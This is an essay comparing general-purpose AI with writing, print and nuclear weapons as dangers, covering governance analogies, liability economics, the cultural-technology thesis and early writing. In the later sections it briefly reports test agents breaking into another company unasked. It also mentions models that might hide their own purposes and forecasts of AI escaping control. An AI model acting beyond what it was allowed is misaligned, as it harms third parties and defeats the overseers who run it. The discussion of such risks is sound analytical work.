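# AI compared with writing and with nuclear weapons as dangerous technologies

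## What each comparison claims and how to test it

General-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) is software that can do many kinds of work, such as drafting text, writing program code, translating, analysing data, and answering questions about medicine or law. It reached the general public in late 2022 with OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, and researchers, company heads and governments have argued ever since about how dangerous it is and what to do about it. Much of the argument relies on comparisons with older technologies, two of which lead to nearly opposite conclusions. Some people say AI is like writing and printing in that it is useful for nearly everything, impossible to confine, and harmful mostly through what people and institutions do with it. Others liken it to nuclear weapons because they think a few failures could be catastrophic, so governments have to control the technology itself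 as well as its users.

Developers make an AI model by feeding a program enormous amounts of text and other data and letting it adjust billions of internal numbers until its output improves, rather than by writing out the model's behaviour line by line. The finished numbers, called the model's weights, hold what it has learned, and anyone who has the file containing them can run and alter the model. Compute is the computing power needed to train or run a model, counted in arithmetic operations (FLOP). A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. Training one requires a great deal of compute, on specialised chips in large data centres, while copying its weights is about as easy as copying any other large file. Much of the disagreement over the two comparisons stems from how much harder it is to train a model than to copy it.

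### The two arguments at their strongest

The best-known statement on the nuclear side is a single sentence that the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published on 30 May 2023. It says the whole world should make it a priority to reduce the risk of AI wiping out humanity, "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". According to the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who both won the Turing Award for computer science, and the heads of two leading AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The sentence is deliberately short, and the Center's *Statement on AI Risk* says it is meant to make the most severe worries easier to voice and to show how many experts share them.

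The signatories literally said only that AI's danger ranks beside that of nuclear war, not that AI works like a bomb or that the same controls would suit it. The full nuclear argument goes further, roughly as follows. A sufficiently capable model, if misused or out of its operators' control, could do harm from which a society cannot recover, so waiting to learn from the first accident is too dangerous. Penalties after the event are useless if the event is large enough. Control therefore has to come earlier, while developers are still building the technology, when governments can regulate the chips, the data centres and the few companies able to pay for them. The policy that follows is non-proliferation, which means limiting harm by keeping a technology out of most hands. Altman himself moved towards this policy when he suggested an international body for AI modelled on the International Atomic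 Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear material around the world. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a report for the RAND Corporation, recounts his suggestion.

On the other side, *Large AI Models Are Cultural and Social Technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik, Shalizi and colleagues, 2025) compares such models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which all let people draw on what others have already worked out. The accompanying policy argument is that AI helps with nearly every task, so withholding it would deny its benefits to nearly everyone. It is also easy to copy, so a ban would mostly burden the people who obey it. And a text does nothing until a person or an organisation acts on it, when the law of fraud, libel or professional negligence already applies. On this argument, governments should rely on liability, which makes whoever causes a harm pay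 for it afterwards, and on resilience, which means making society better able to prevent, absorb and repair harm once the technology has spread.

Each argument depends on assumptions that the other side denies. The writing argument holds only if AI's harms are small and gradual enough for people to repair, and if AI does nothing without a user. The nuclear argument holds only if catastrophe is a real possibility and some input is scarce enough to control.

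The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Today's AI Threat* calls the comparison between AI and sudden nuclear war misleadingly simple. It compares AI instead to nuclear winter, in which disruptions spread through global systems in an uncertain chain. Its examples are disinformation, political polarisation and synthetic media. These do harm through readers, voters and institutions, as print did, so the nuclear winter comparison is closer to the comparison with writing than its name suggests.

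### How an argument from analogy works

An argument from analogy has a known case, a new case, a list of features that the two share, and a claim that those features cause the outcome. Without the causal claim, the list doesn't support any conclusion about the new case, however long it is. In *Models and Analogies in Science* (1966), the philosopher Mary Hesse called the likenesses between two cases horizontal relations and the causal links within each case vertical relations. A good analogy needs both, and the vertical relations must involve the features that the cases share.

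A comparison can mislead even when every likeness it cites is real. In 1785 the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid thought it reasonable to suppose that the other planets had inhabitants because they resemble the Earth. They circle the sun and get their light from it, several turn on their axes, some have moons, and all obey the same law of gravitation. But life as we know it depends on such things as temperature, atmosphere and liquid water, and the planets differ in these.

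The nuclear comparison is open to the same mistake. Vermeer lists three similarities between AI and nuclear technology: both have peaceful and military uses ("dual use"), both require a very high level of technology and expertise, and some people regard both as a threat to humanity's existence. These similarities don't show that an inspection agency would work for AI, because none of them is what made nuclear inspection work. On Vermeer's account, efforts against proliferation came to concentrate on physical things that inspectors can watch, namely weapons tests, delivery systems and fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium that every nuclear weapon needs. The end products of AI development are digital, such as weights, code and user interfaces. Vermeer concludes that the nuclear model will have limited application unless somebody finds an equivalent physical asset. Advanced chips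 are the obvious candidate, but whether they can serve the same purpose as fissile material depends on the properties of chips, not on the dangers that AI and nuclear weapons share.

The same comparison can therefore support one conclusion without supporting another. The 2023 signatories needed to claim only that the harm could be very large. Advocates of an inspection agency also need to claim that there would be something for inspectors to inspect.

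The writing comparison also relies on a causal claim, though its supporters state it less often. It is reassuring because societies absorbed writing and print. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, notes that writing spread over centuries and that print took decades to spread and to be governed, whereas generative AI reached hundreds of millions of users within a year or two of its release. If societies absorbed the earlier technologies because slow spread gave institutions time to adapt, then the broad use and cheap copying that AI shares with print are not grounds for expecting the same outcome.

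Critics of analogies make the opposite error about as often. They reject a comparison because of some difference, such as that software does not explode or that books do not write themselves, even when the difference does not affect the cause the comparison relies on.

### General-purpose technologies and the six questions

Economists call technologies like writing "general purpose technologies", though they coined the term with engines in mind. Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg's *General Purpose Technologies* (1995) lists three features of such a technology: most of the economy uses it, it keeps improving, and it prompts further inventions in the fields that use it. Their examples were the steam engine, the electric motor and semiconductors. The electric motor illustrates the third feature. A factory owner who replaced one big steam engine with many electric motors could put a motor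 on each machine and rearrange the floor, and such gains made it worthwhile to improve motors further.

Writing and print have all three marks of a general-purpose technology. Nuclear weapons improved for decades, but only armed forces use them; power stations and medical isotopes come from the same physics but are different products. The three marks measure a technology's usefulness and spread, which affect how much a society would lose by confining it, but they don't measure how bad its worst misuse could be. Someone can therefore call AI a general-purpose technology and also hold the nuclear view of its dangers, as Makrehchi does.

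Six questions bring the dangers in as well.

| Question | Writing | Print | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| How broad is its use? | Administration, contracts, science, worship, private letters | The same, wherever many copies help | War and the threat of war |
| What is the worst harm from one use? | Whatever readers do at a text's urging | The same, with far more readers | The destruction of a city; a war with many weapons could threaten civilisation |
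| Does it need a scarce input? | Trained writers; the materials are common | Presses, type and skilled printers, costly but obtainable | Enriched uranium or plutonium |
| What does a copy cost? | Hours or months of hand labour | Little, once the type is set | A large sum each time, since every weapon needs its own fissile material |
| Can anyone separate the harmful uses? | Hardly: the same skill produces a ledger and a forgery | Only title by title | Partly: reactors and bombs share materials, but inspectors can measure and count them |
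| Can it act without a user? | No | No | No |

The more widely a technology is used, the more people lose when it is confined. Whether confinement can work at all depends on how scarce the inputs are and how hard the technology is to copy. A ban can prevent the harm and keep the benefit only if the two can be separated. A society can safely learn from its mistakes only if the worst harm from a single use is limited. Writing and nuclear weapons differ greatly on all of these properties, and print is close to writing.

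The bottom row differs from the others because an AI agent, meaning an AI system that carries out many steps towards a goal with tools such as a web browser, may take a step that nobody asked for. Books and warheads do not select their own readers or targets. To the extent that agents act unasked, neither comparison offers a precedent, because every rule about writing or nuclear weapons could ultimately be addressed to a person.

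### Why the answers matter: liability against regulation

The size of the worst harm directly affects the choice of policy. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell compared liability, which leaves people free to act but makes them pay for any harm they cause, with safety regulation, which sets the precautions they must take beforehand. He found that the choice depends on whether private parties or the authorities know more about the risk, whether those who cause harm could pay for it in full, whether they might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

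The inability to pay matters most here. In Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, a party spends an amount *x* on care, which lowers the probability *p(x)* of an accident that would do harm *h*. Society is best off when the party minimises the cost of care plus the expected harm:

*x* + *p(x)* × *h*

But a party with assets *y* can never pay more than *y*, and victims sue only with some probability *q*. So a self-interested party minimises something smaller:

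*x* + *p(x)* × *q* × min{*h*, *y*}

If a firm's activity carries a 1% risk of a $1 billion harm, the expected harm is $10 million. If the firm could remove the risk entirely for $2 million, doing so would save society $8 million on average. But if the firm has only $10 million in assets, an accident would bankrupt it and leave the victims to bear the other $990 million, even if they always sue. The firm's own expected loss is 1% of $10 million, or $0.1 million, so it will not spend $2 million to remove the risk.

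The same firm may also face a 10% chance of causing a $1 million harm, which it can pay for in full. Its expected payment is again $0.1 million, but this time that equals the expected harm, so the firm will spend up to the right amount on prevention. The two risks are identical to the firm, even though the first is a hundred times worse for everyone else. Liability therefore works for frequent, bounded harms and fails for rare, vast ones.

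The firm would need assets of $200 million before the threat of a lawsuit persuaded it to take the precaution, because its expected payment would then reach $2 million, the cost of the precaution. If victims sued only half the time, it would need $400 million. The incentive depends on the ratio of harm to assets, so even a large company has too little to lose if the possible harm is large enough. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, imagines an electric utility that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing losses in the billions because it has only a hundred million dollars to lose.

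Voluntary insurance does not solve the problem. In the example, a fair premium for full cover would be $10 million, which is everything the firm owns. Nearly all of it would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on other people. Shavell shows that parties with few assets will rationally decline such cover. If they do buy it, and the insurer cannot observe how careful they are, they may take less care than before. A negligence rule, under which a firm that took proper care owes nothing, generally gives firms a stronger incentive to take care than strict liability, under which they pay regardless. In this example the negligence rule makes no difference, because the firm still compares $2 million with $0.1 million.

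The weakness of regulation in Shavell's model is that the regulator cannot tell one party's risk from another's, so it sets a single standard based on the average. Parties with small risks then take too much care, and parties with large risks take too little. Shavell therefore concludes that combining regulation with liability is usually best. Regulation alone does equally well only when parties have so few assets, or are so unlikely to be sued, that liability no longer induces any of them to exceed the standard.

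For AI, the chance of a lawsuit may matter as much as the assets. Shavell points out that victims often fail to sue when a harm is hard to trace to its source or is spread thinly over many people. Both conditions are easy to imagine with an open-weight model, because anyone can download the weights, and a stranger could alter a copy, use it and disappear.

If AI can do vast harm, Shavell's reasoning supports rules that apply before the harm occurs. But his regulator sets a standard of care for everyone who engages in an activity, which is more like a building code than an arms treaty. Supporters of the nuclear comparison can overlook that they need a further argument for keeping AI in few hands, based on how scarce its inputs are and how easily it can be copied.

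### What comparative reviews conclude

Vermeer examined nuclear technology, the Internet, encryption and genetic engineering. He chose them mainly because influential people were already proposing them as models for governing AI, so he did not include writing or print. He compared them on whether they pose safety or security risks, whether they have both civil and military uses, how hard it is to enter the field, and whether there are physical assets to control.

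If AI poses serious risks of broad harm, takes large resources to acquire and use, and depends on physical assets that somebody can monitor, then parts of the nuclear model may suit it. If it poses minimal risks, governments can leave most of its governance to private standards bodies, as they did with the Internet. An AI that is easy to build but still dangerous fits neither case neatly, because it would spread like print while its danger would be closer to that of a weapon.

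Vermeer uses encryption as a warning for that possibility. The United States restricted exports of strong encryption software for years. Determined users obtained it anyway, American firms lost sales to foreign competitors, and the versions deliberately weakened for export left security holes that engineers were still finding decades later. He therefore advises caution about any policy that depends heavily on controlling the distribution of software or model weights.

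For the hardest case, Vermeer prefers the example of genetic engineering. In the 1970s, researchers voluntarily halted certain experiments on recombinant DNA (genetic material spliced together from different organisms). In 1975, a conference of about 140 people at Asilomar in California agreed on the restrictions under which work could resume. That pause held, but a later one did not. Scientists called for a pause on altering the DNA of human embryos until they could agree on how to do it safely and ethically, but in 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of gene-edited babies, and a court sent him to prison. Vermeer attributes the earlier success to a small community with a narrow technical question. Commercial AI in the 2020s has neither, which makes this the weakest of his models, and he concedes that agreement on some AI activities may prove out of reach.

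Makrehchi's paper is a conceptual essay and does not systematically review evidence. He proposes that people look at AI in three ways at once, as a risk comparable to nuclear technology, as a transformation comparable to the Industrial Revolution, and as a continuation of fifty years of computing, from the personal computer through the Internet to the smartphone. He expects familiar tools such as audits, standards and liability to handle most uses. For extreme uses, he wants thresholds for dangerous capabilities, staged release and international coordination. He also proposes signs that would show AI departing from the familiar pattern, including systems that materially improve their own training without human oversight and harm that grows faster than the ability to supervise it.

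He bases his reassurance on history, arguing that no past upheaval escaped governance for good. His evidence is a list of seven events, and it is weaker than it looks. He says evolving states and markets absorbed the Columbian Exchange, the transfer of people, crops and diseases between the hemispheres after 1492. But those states and markets were largely European, and most of the indigenous population of the Americas died. The list also includes the nuclear age, which began only in 1945, a short period from which to infer that deterrence and treaties will always hold. The list also has a selection problem, because if a technology had ended civilisation, nobody would be left to write its history.

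The two reviews seem to contradict each other on how hard AI is to obtain. Vermeer lists a very high threshold of technology and expertise as a similarity between AI and nuclear technology, while Makrehchi holds that AI has far lower barriers to entry and that the key difference is how fast it spreads. They are probably describing different stages. Training a frontier model takes chips, money and skill that few organisations have, so the nuclear comparison partly holds at that stage. Makrehchi's claim fits the later stage, after developers release the weights or others learn the methods, when AI spreads more like a printed text, only faster. A government that wants to control AI through scarce inputs therefore has to act at the training stage. Once someone publishes or steals the weights, it can rely only on rules about use and any defences it has built by then.

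## The argument that AI models are a technology like writing and print

In an early example of the two comparisons appearing together, Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri asked at a Senate hearing on 16 May 2023 whether AI would be like the printing press, which spread knowledge and power widely, or "more like the atom bomb", Courthouse News reported. The hearing took place two weeks before the Center for AI Safety published its sentence on extinction. Sam Altman, a witness, called the AI boom a possible "printing press moment", but he also urged the senators to regulate it, according to CNN (2023). Hawley used the press as an example of a good outcome and Altman seems to have used it to mean a big change, but neither use implies a particular government policy.

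Two months later, Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching organisation fast.ai, used the comparison to argue about policy. His *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) opposed *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper that proposed safety standards, and possibly licences, for developers of the most capable models. Howard compares a general-purpose model to a pen or a computer, and argues that a developer can't build one that is incapable of harmful tasks, just as a manufacturer can't build a computer that is incapable of sending a blackmail threat. A regulator who insists on a guarantee of safety must therefore keep people away from the model itself and let them use only a narrow service. Only a few companies, and anyone able to steal the weights, would then have full access, and Howard considers that concentration of power a grave danger in its own right. He would rather regulate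 use, so that whoever does harm with a tool is responsible for it, and the toolmaker usually isn't unless it was negligent or clearly contributed.

Howard also objects to the white paper's use of "proliferation" for the copying of models, because people associate the word with nuclear weapons and talk about installing or sharing other software. But he himself stresses that anyone who has the weights can pass them on for free, which weakens his objection. The real disagreement is about whether the people who receive the weights will, on balance, make everyone else safer. Howard expects they will, because most people mean no harm and can use AI to protect themselves against the few who do. That is plausible where defence is about as easy as attack. Howard raises a harder case himself, a benchtop DNA printer that could produce a dangerous pathogen. He admits that securing every such machine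 would be a big job, but says it would be a smaller one than restricting all the world's computers.

### Gopnik's thesis and the article in *Science*

Alison Gopnik, a psychologist and philosopher at Berkeley who studies how children learn, compares AI with the means by which people learn from one another, whereas Howard's pen is a tool for expressing one's own thoughts. Willison (2025) quotes her essay "Stone Soup AI", where she calls large models "cultural technologies", like writing, print, libraries, search engines and Wikipedia, and rejects the common idea that they are individual intelligent agents. She had held this view for some time, and her co-author Cosma Shalizi, a statistician, believes he coined the name "Gopnikism" for it in late 2022 or early 2023.

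All technologies are cultural in the loose sense that people teach them to each other. In *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions*, Shalizi (2025) reserves the term "cultural" for technologies that change how people teach each other. Print is cultural in this sense because it changes how farmers learn about ploughs, unlike a better plough, which changes farming itself. Shalizi puts large models in the same class as the paper card catalogues he used as a student, which also brought inquirers into contact with other minds. He thinks fearing that the models will grow into uncontrollable intelligences makes about as much sense as fearing that a catalogue will go feral.

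Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues published the full argument in *Science* in March 2025. Their paper, *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, begins with two ways people draw on what others know. Writing, print and internet search give them access to what others have recorded. Markets, bureaucracies and elections combine what millions of people know or want into something simple enough to act on, such as a price, an official category or an election result.

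The next step is that large models do both of these things. They depend on text and images that people made and that the internet turned into machine-readable form. Shalizi describes the statistics. A model gives every possible next word a probability, given the words before it, and training adjusts the weights so that the text people really wrote becomes as probable as possible:

maximise the sum of log *p*(word *t* | words 1 to *t* − 1)

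The model answers a prompt by sampling words that are likely to follow it. It treats similar contexts alike, so it can respond sensibly to a prompt nobody has written before.

Like a library catalogue, a model can point to existing writing, but it can also rework it. It can turn a plain argument into flowery metaphor, or ornate prose into plain language. Farrell and colleagues argue that someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing, through a machine, with thousands of earlier applicants who wrote application letters and with the workers who rated the model's drafts during training.

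The authors conclude from this that researchers should study the effects of large models as social scientists have studied those of print, markets and bureaucracy. They don't claim that the effects will be small. They point out that print helped to bring about the Enlightenment and the French Revolution, while Wikipedia is a new cultural technology whose effects may be limited. Steam and electricity changed societies without being cultural technologies. Researchers can therefore infer what sort of effects to look for from AI's being a cultural technology, but not how large those effects will be.

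### What a price leaves out

Farrell and colleagues call prices, election results and official statistics "lossy" representations, meaning that each is incomplete and selective and cannot be turned back into what it summarises.

When frost destroys part of Brazil's coffee crop, the world price rises, and a café owner in Oslo buys less coffee or charges more for it, even if she never hears of the frost. The economist Friedrich Hayek saw this as the great merit of prices, because they compress detail that no buyer could follow into one number. But that number leaves a lot out. It reflects what buyers pay for and can omit the damage from carbon emissions, unless a government taxes them. The café owner also can't tell from the price why it rose, since a frost, a dock strike and a fashion for espresso could all produce the same price. This loss of detail is also what makes prices useful, because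 a price that kept every detail would be as hard to use as the economy itself.

Problems can build up unnoticed in whatever a summary omits. Before 2008, as Farrell and colleagues recount, central banks watched a few key variables and paid little attention to the housing market, where the instability behind the financial crisis was growing. Summaries also favour some people over others. In nineteenth-century Chicago, merchants sorted grain into a few broad grades so that buyers could trade it without inspecting it. The owners of the grain elevators then mixed just enough good grain into poor grain to lift the whole lot into a higher-priced grade. The farmers who had sold to them felt robbed but found it hard to explain how, because the grading scale looked technical.

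A large model compresses text in a comparable way. It tends to be most accurate about situations common in its training data and least accurate about rare or new ones. A ministry that used a model to summarise 50,000 public comments would probably get a good account of the main complaints. But the summary might omit the one letter that reported a fault nobody else had noticed, which could be the one the ministry most needed. If the ministry also used such summaries to judge its local offices, staff would soon learn to write reports that the model summarised favourably.

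These predictions rest on the kind of causal link a good analogy needs, because compression produces the blind spots in both the old cases and the new one. The essay *Why AI Is Not the New Printing Press* objects that the comparison with print is a false equivalence, like equating killing a rat with killing a human because both are living things. This objection defeats the looser argument that AI needn't trouble anybody because technology has always shaped how people think. It has less force against a prediction about what summaries lose. It regains its force when someone infers from "AI compresses human knowledge, as markets and print do" that nobody could do enormous harm with AI, since compression has no bearing on the worst thing a user might attempt.

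### The harms it expects and the remedies it offers

The harms that Farrell and colleagues list build up across many users. They expect misinformation and bias, as critics of print and television did with good reason. They expect some people to lose their jobs, as did clerks, typists and the human "computers" who did calculations by hand. They also worry that culture will become more uniform, because a model reproduces what is common better than what is rare. They recall that the sociologist Max Weber feared markets and bureaucracies would reduce life to routine, while John Stuart Mill thought trade would acquaint people with other ways of living. Large models could have either effect, and Farrell and colleagues suggest building groups of different models and setting up debates between them to preserve a range of views.

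Their remaining worry is about power. Writers and publishers need each other, but each makes more money when the other takes a smaller share. Digital copying had already put local newspapers and academic journals at a disadvantage. Large models process nearly everything at once and belong to a few companies, which can keep the gains for themselves. Howard also fears concentrated ownership, but he expects licensing to make it worse.

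The authors look for remedies in the institutions that grew up around earlier technologies. Societies developed editors, peer review and libel law to manage print. For democracies and markets, they developed election law, deposit insurance and, in the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the sale of shares. The authors add that these institutions worked unevenly and needed constant revision.

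Deposit insurance shows how much such an institution can do. A bank lends out most of the money people deposit, so even a sound bank will fail if enough depositors want their money on the same day. Each depositor therefore has a reason to withdraw if the others might. A government guarantee of deposits up to some limit removes that reason for small savers and prevents most runs.

The example also changes the policy that follows from the comparison. Libel law is a form of liability, but deposit insurance is set up before a bank fails, and governments that offer it also supervise the banks, because banks can take more risks when their depositors have stopped worrying. The institutions that brought these technologies under control look more like Shavell's mixture of regulation and liability than the liability on which Howard mainly relies. Someone can accept the whole *Science* article and still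 want rules for AI companies before anything goes wrong.

The remedies are also incomplete. None of the institutions the paper lists gives a displaced typist a new job or keeps a culture varied. The paper also doesn't say which body should do for a chatbot what an editor does for a newspaper. That is the harder part of the problem, because an editor reads an article before thousands of people see it, whereas a chatbot writes a new answer for each user.

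### Whether models have goals

Using the comparison to judge the dangers of AI requires some assumptions that the history of print cannot establish. One is that AI models have no goals. Shalizi says they have no beliefs, desires or intentions, and not even the kind of goal that a thermostat has. If a user tells a model to be an agent, it produces the sort of text that would follow a description of an agent, which in his view is different from being one.

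Farrell and colleagues make the same distinction by comparing models with people and other animals, which perceive a changing world, revise their picture of it and form new goals. They concede that an artificial system could in principle do this, since human brains do. But they describe all such systems as very far from human capacities, and they treat how to handle them as a separate question from the effects of large models now.

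That separation was easier to maintain when chatbots only produced text for a person to read. Developers now connect the same models to web browsers and command lines, and software carries out what the models write. If a model continues a description of an agent with a command to delete a file, and a program runs the command, the file is deleted whether or not the model wanted anything. Unlike a card catalogue, a model connected this way can act on the world, so the reassurance would fail even if Shalizi were entirely right about what models are.

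Underwood (2025) describes cultural technologies more broadly, as working by "transmitting and enacting patterns of behavior". A system that has absorbed how people write programs, negotiate or break into computers, and can then do these things, fits that description, even though it does much more than give people access to information.

The assumption is also less reassuring than it seems, because things without goals can do terrible damage. *Understanding AI as a social technology* (Farrell, 2025) makes this point using shoggoths, the shapeless servants that rebel against their masters in H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories. AI engineers borrowed the name for language models that might hide purposes of their own. Henry Farrell, a political scientist and co-author of the article, replies that people have lived with shoggoths for centuries in the form of markets, bureaucracies and even electoral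 democracy. These systems have no intentions and cannot care whom they harm, yet they expand and reshape lives. He offers this view as an alternative both to *AI 2027*, which forecasts that AI will outgrow human control within a few years, and to the rival essay "AI as Normal Technology", which expects slow adoption.

Farrell's examples are people who lose their jobs or become entangled in official decisions, but bureaucracies have done far worse. In China at the end of the 1950s, provincial officials reported harvests much larger than the real ones. The central government took grain based on those figures, and tens of millions of people starved. The figures were a lossy representation in the *Science* article's sense, and no part of the system had famine as its goal. Readers who find Farrell and colleagues' comparison reassuring are probably thinking only of books, but it also groups AI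 with bureaucracy, whose failures have killed on the scale of a major war.

### Training by trial and error

The most serious technical objection is that developers no longer train models only to reproduce human text. After that first stage they set the model tasks with answers that a computer can check, such as a mathematical problem or a program that must pass certain tests. The model makes many attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. This is a form of reinforcement learning, and it is an important part of how developers build "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before they answer. The quantity it maximises is different:

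maximise the sum, over possible answers, of *p*(answer | task) × score(answer)

Suppose people have nearly always used method A for a certain kind of problem, and it works 30% of the time. Only one written solution in a hundred uses method B, which works 90% of the time. A model that matched the text perfectly would use B once in a hundred attempts and succeed about 31% of the time. If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, trial and error will push the model towards B until its success rate approaches 90%. Its output will then be very different from the text it started from. The same process can reward a combination of steps that no one wrote down, provided the model produces it by chance at least once.

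The economist Tyler Cowen raised the objection with Gopnik in October 2025 on his podcast, Conversations with Tyler (*Alison Gopnik on Childhood Learning, AI as a Cultural Technology*). He said that the *Science* article left out reasoning models, which could already prove some theorems and make small discoveries that were not on the internet. Gopnik answered that reasoning models work the same way as other models. She said the web contains many examples of people solving problems step by step, and a model can find the general pattern in those steps and apply it elsewhere.

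Cowen replied that if he wrote a new economics problem, the model would beat most economists at it. Gopnik asked whether he or the Berkeley library knew more. A written legal code contains more law than any lawyer remembers, but nobody thinks the code is a lawyer. She said she would be impressed by a system that designed experiments and learned something about the world that the people around it didn't know. Cowen thought this was already happening in biology. Gopnik remained sceptical but said nobody yet knew how things would turn out.

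Gopnik's reply explains where the steps come from, but not which steps survive. In the example above, people wrote down both methods, and the preference for B came from the checker. The library comparison has no counterpart to this, because a library doesn't get better at mathematics by testing the methods in its books. Her explanation of why models state falsehoods has a similar gap. She says their training aims at what people will like rather than at truth, which fairly describes training on human ratings. But training on whether a program passes its tests aims at something closer to the truth, at least within the narrow field the tests cover.

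Shalizi's argument about goals rests on the claim that the models only sample from the text people have produced. He acknowledges in a footnote that developers can deliberately train a model to depart from its source text, and that training on human ratings already does so to some extent. He sees this as an artistic and technical opportunity, and admires a hobbyist who trained an image model almost entirely on its own earlier output until it drew its own fantasy world. But it also undercuts his argument, because training that rewards success at a task can produce a system that keeps correcting its course until it succeeds, which is roughly the sense in which a thermostat has a goal.

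People still contribute a great deal. They wrote the text the model first learned from, chose the tasks and built the checkers. Gopnik's thesis therefore needs amending rather than abandoning as an account of where AI's abilities come from, but it is weaker as an account of danger. If a model could only reorganise what people had written, a well-read expert could in principle know the worst it might contain. Once a model can find a way of breaking into a computer that nobody has written down, the danger is no longer limited to what people have written.

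### Harm through people, and the time to adapt

Howard also assumes that harm always passes through a person. In his view, models are mathematical functions that take in numbers and return numbers, so developing one cannot be harmful, and harm becomes possible only when somebody connects the model to a system that does something. This argument is most useful as a guide to where regulators should look. He proposes that anyone who connects AI to sensitive infrastructure should have to disclose it, and that some kinds of connection should need a safety audit first.

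Development and use overlap more than he supposes. Developers have to run a model, often with tools attached, to train and test it. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was still testing broke into another company, Hugging Face. A person had started the test, but nobody had chosen Hugging Face as a target.

Even when a person chooses every step, the harm has no natural limit, because the damage depends on what the model's help makes possible. But because a person has to act, others can intervene, for example at the laboratory that sells the DNA or the bank that moves the money. This works well for harms that depend on a few such institutions, but badly for those that need only a laptop.

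The last assumption is that institutions will have time to adapt. Farrell and colleagues say that the institutions around print and markets came from long, organised effort by people inside and outside those trades. Farrell adds that change is likely to be slow with AI too, because a powerful technology has its full effect only after firms, professions and governments reorganise around it, and people fight over every such change. This is a good argument about productivity and employment, but it is weaker for misuse, because criminals can use AI without waiting for institutions to reorganise.

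Howard's evidence that "we have time" is thin. He cites a 2023 forecast that put the chance of transformative artificial general intelligence (AI able to do most human work) by 2043 below 1%. The forecast predates reasoning models, and even if it is right, it doesn't show how fast institutions can respond, which is the question here. He also quotes two policy analysts, Patrick Grady and Daniel Castro, who say that panics over the printing press, the phonograph and the cinema rose and faded without much regulation. They are wrong about the press, which states and churches licensed and censored for centuries.

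Deposit insurance is a better example of when safeguards arrive. The United States had banks and bank runs from its early years, but Congress created federal deposit insurance only in 1933, after thousands of banks had failed. The remedy was good, and the country could learn from the disaster because it survived.

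## Writing: its effects and the laws against teaching it

People have blamed writing for weakening minds and making tyranny easier. Several American states once made it a crime to teach enslaved people to write.

One of the oldest surviving complaints about writing is in the *Phaedrus*, Plato's dialogue from the fourth century BC. In the translation published by the Perseus digital library, Socrates tells of the Egyptian god Theuth showing his inventions to King Thamus. Theuth promises that writing will make the Egyptians wiser and improve their memories. Thamus answers that Theuth is too fond of his invention to judge what it will do to people. He says that those who rely on written marks will stop exercising their memories, and that those who read widely without a teacher will seem wise while knowing very little.

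Socrates adds that a text is like a painted figure, which looks alive but can't answer questions. A text also reaches everyone, including people who can't understand it, and its author is not there to correct them. Socrates prefers conversation, in which a teacher can choose the pupil and answer objections.

Plato wasn't proposing a ban on writing. Earlier in the *Phaedrus*, Socrates says there is no disgrace in writing, only in writing badly, and Plato put the whole argument in writing. Theuth's word for his invention, *pharmakon*, can mean either medicine or poison (Branemrys, 2014, *Phaedrus Part IV Pharmakon and Logos*).

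Thamus was probably right that people who can look things up memorise less, but that is a modest harm, and readers who mind it can still learn things by heart. Uncontrolled circulation is harder to deal with, because an author can't call back a text that has reached the wrong reader. The complaint that a text can't answer questions doesn't apply to a chatbot, but if anything, a chatbot's answers make it easier for its users to seem wise.

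### Writing and the early state

The political charge against writing is that it helped rulers tax people who never learned to read. The earliest known texts, on clay tablets from Uruk in southern Mesopotamia, date from shortly before 3000 BC, and most are accounts of grain, animals, rations and labour. The political scientist James Scott, in *Against the Grain* (2017), argues that such records made states possible. Grain ripens above ground at a predictable time, so a tax collector can see it, measure it and carry it away. To take a share of every harvest, a ruler also needs to know who farms which field and what each household owes. Opie and Atkinson, in *The real reason states first emerged thousands of years ago*, summarise Scott's first states as protection rackets that forced people to grow grain and lived on the proceeds.

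The French anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss had made a harsher version of this argument in "A Writing Lesson", a chapter of *Tristes Tropiques* (1955). The chapter begins with his visit to the Nambikwara of Brazil, who had no writing. Lévi-Strauss handed out paper and pencils, and most people drew wavy lines in imitation of his notes. Their chief asked for a writing pad and answered Lévi-Strauss's questions by drawing lines on it, which both men pretended to read. Later, before an assembly of 75 people, the chief took a scribbled sheet from a basket and for two hours pretended to read from it who should receive which gift. Lévi-Strauss thought the chief wanted to convince his companions that he shared the white man's secrets.

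Lévi-Strauss then turned to world history, arguing that people had developed farming and domesticated animals without writing, and that for some five thousand years after its invention knowledge "fluctuated more than it increased". The one thing that had always accompanied writing, he said, was the growth of cities and empires, with their castes and classes. He concluded that writing's primary function was "to facilitate slavery" and that its use for learning and pleasure was secondary.

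The chief's story is weak evidence for such a broad claim. He couldn't write and was borrowing the visitor's prestige. That didn't help him for long, since Lévi-Strauss reports that most of his people later abandoned him. *Middles (7)* (LaFleur, 2011), which reprints the episode, calls the book's method "anecdotal anthropology". The philosopher Jacques Derrida also disputed the claim that the Nambikwara had not understood writing. As Sean Hawkins recounts, Derrida pointed to Lévi-Strauss's own thesis, which describes them quickly using the new medium to draw kinship diagrams. The larger argument also has exceptions. The Inca governed millions of people with knotted cords instead of a script, and Babylonian astronomers learned to predict eclipses from centuries of written observations.

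Even if writing and states usually appear together, either could have led to the other. In *Writing and the Early State*, Federica Carugati and Giacomo Benati note that little formal work has tested these theories. David Stasavage's 2021 study was an early attempt to estimate writing's effect on the origin of states. Carugati and Benati also ask whether writing made Mesopotamian states more capable once they existed.

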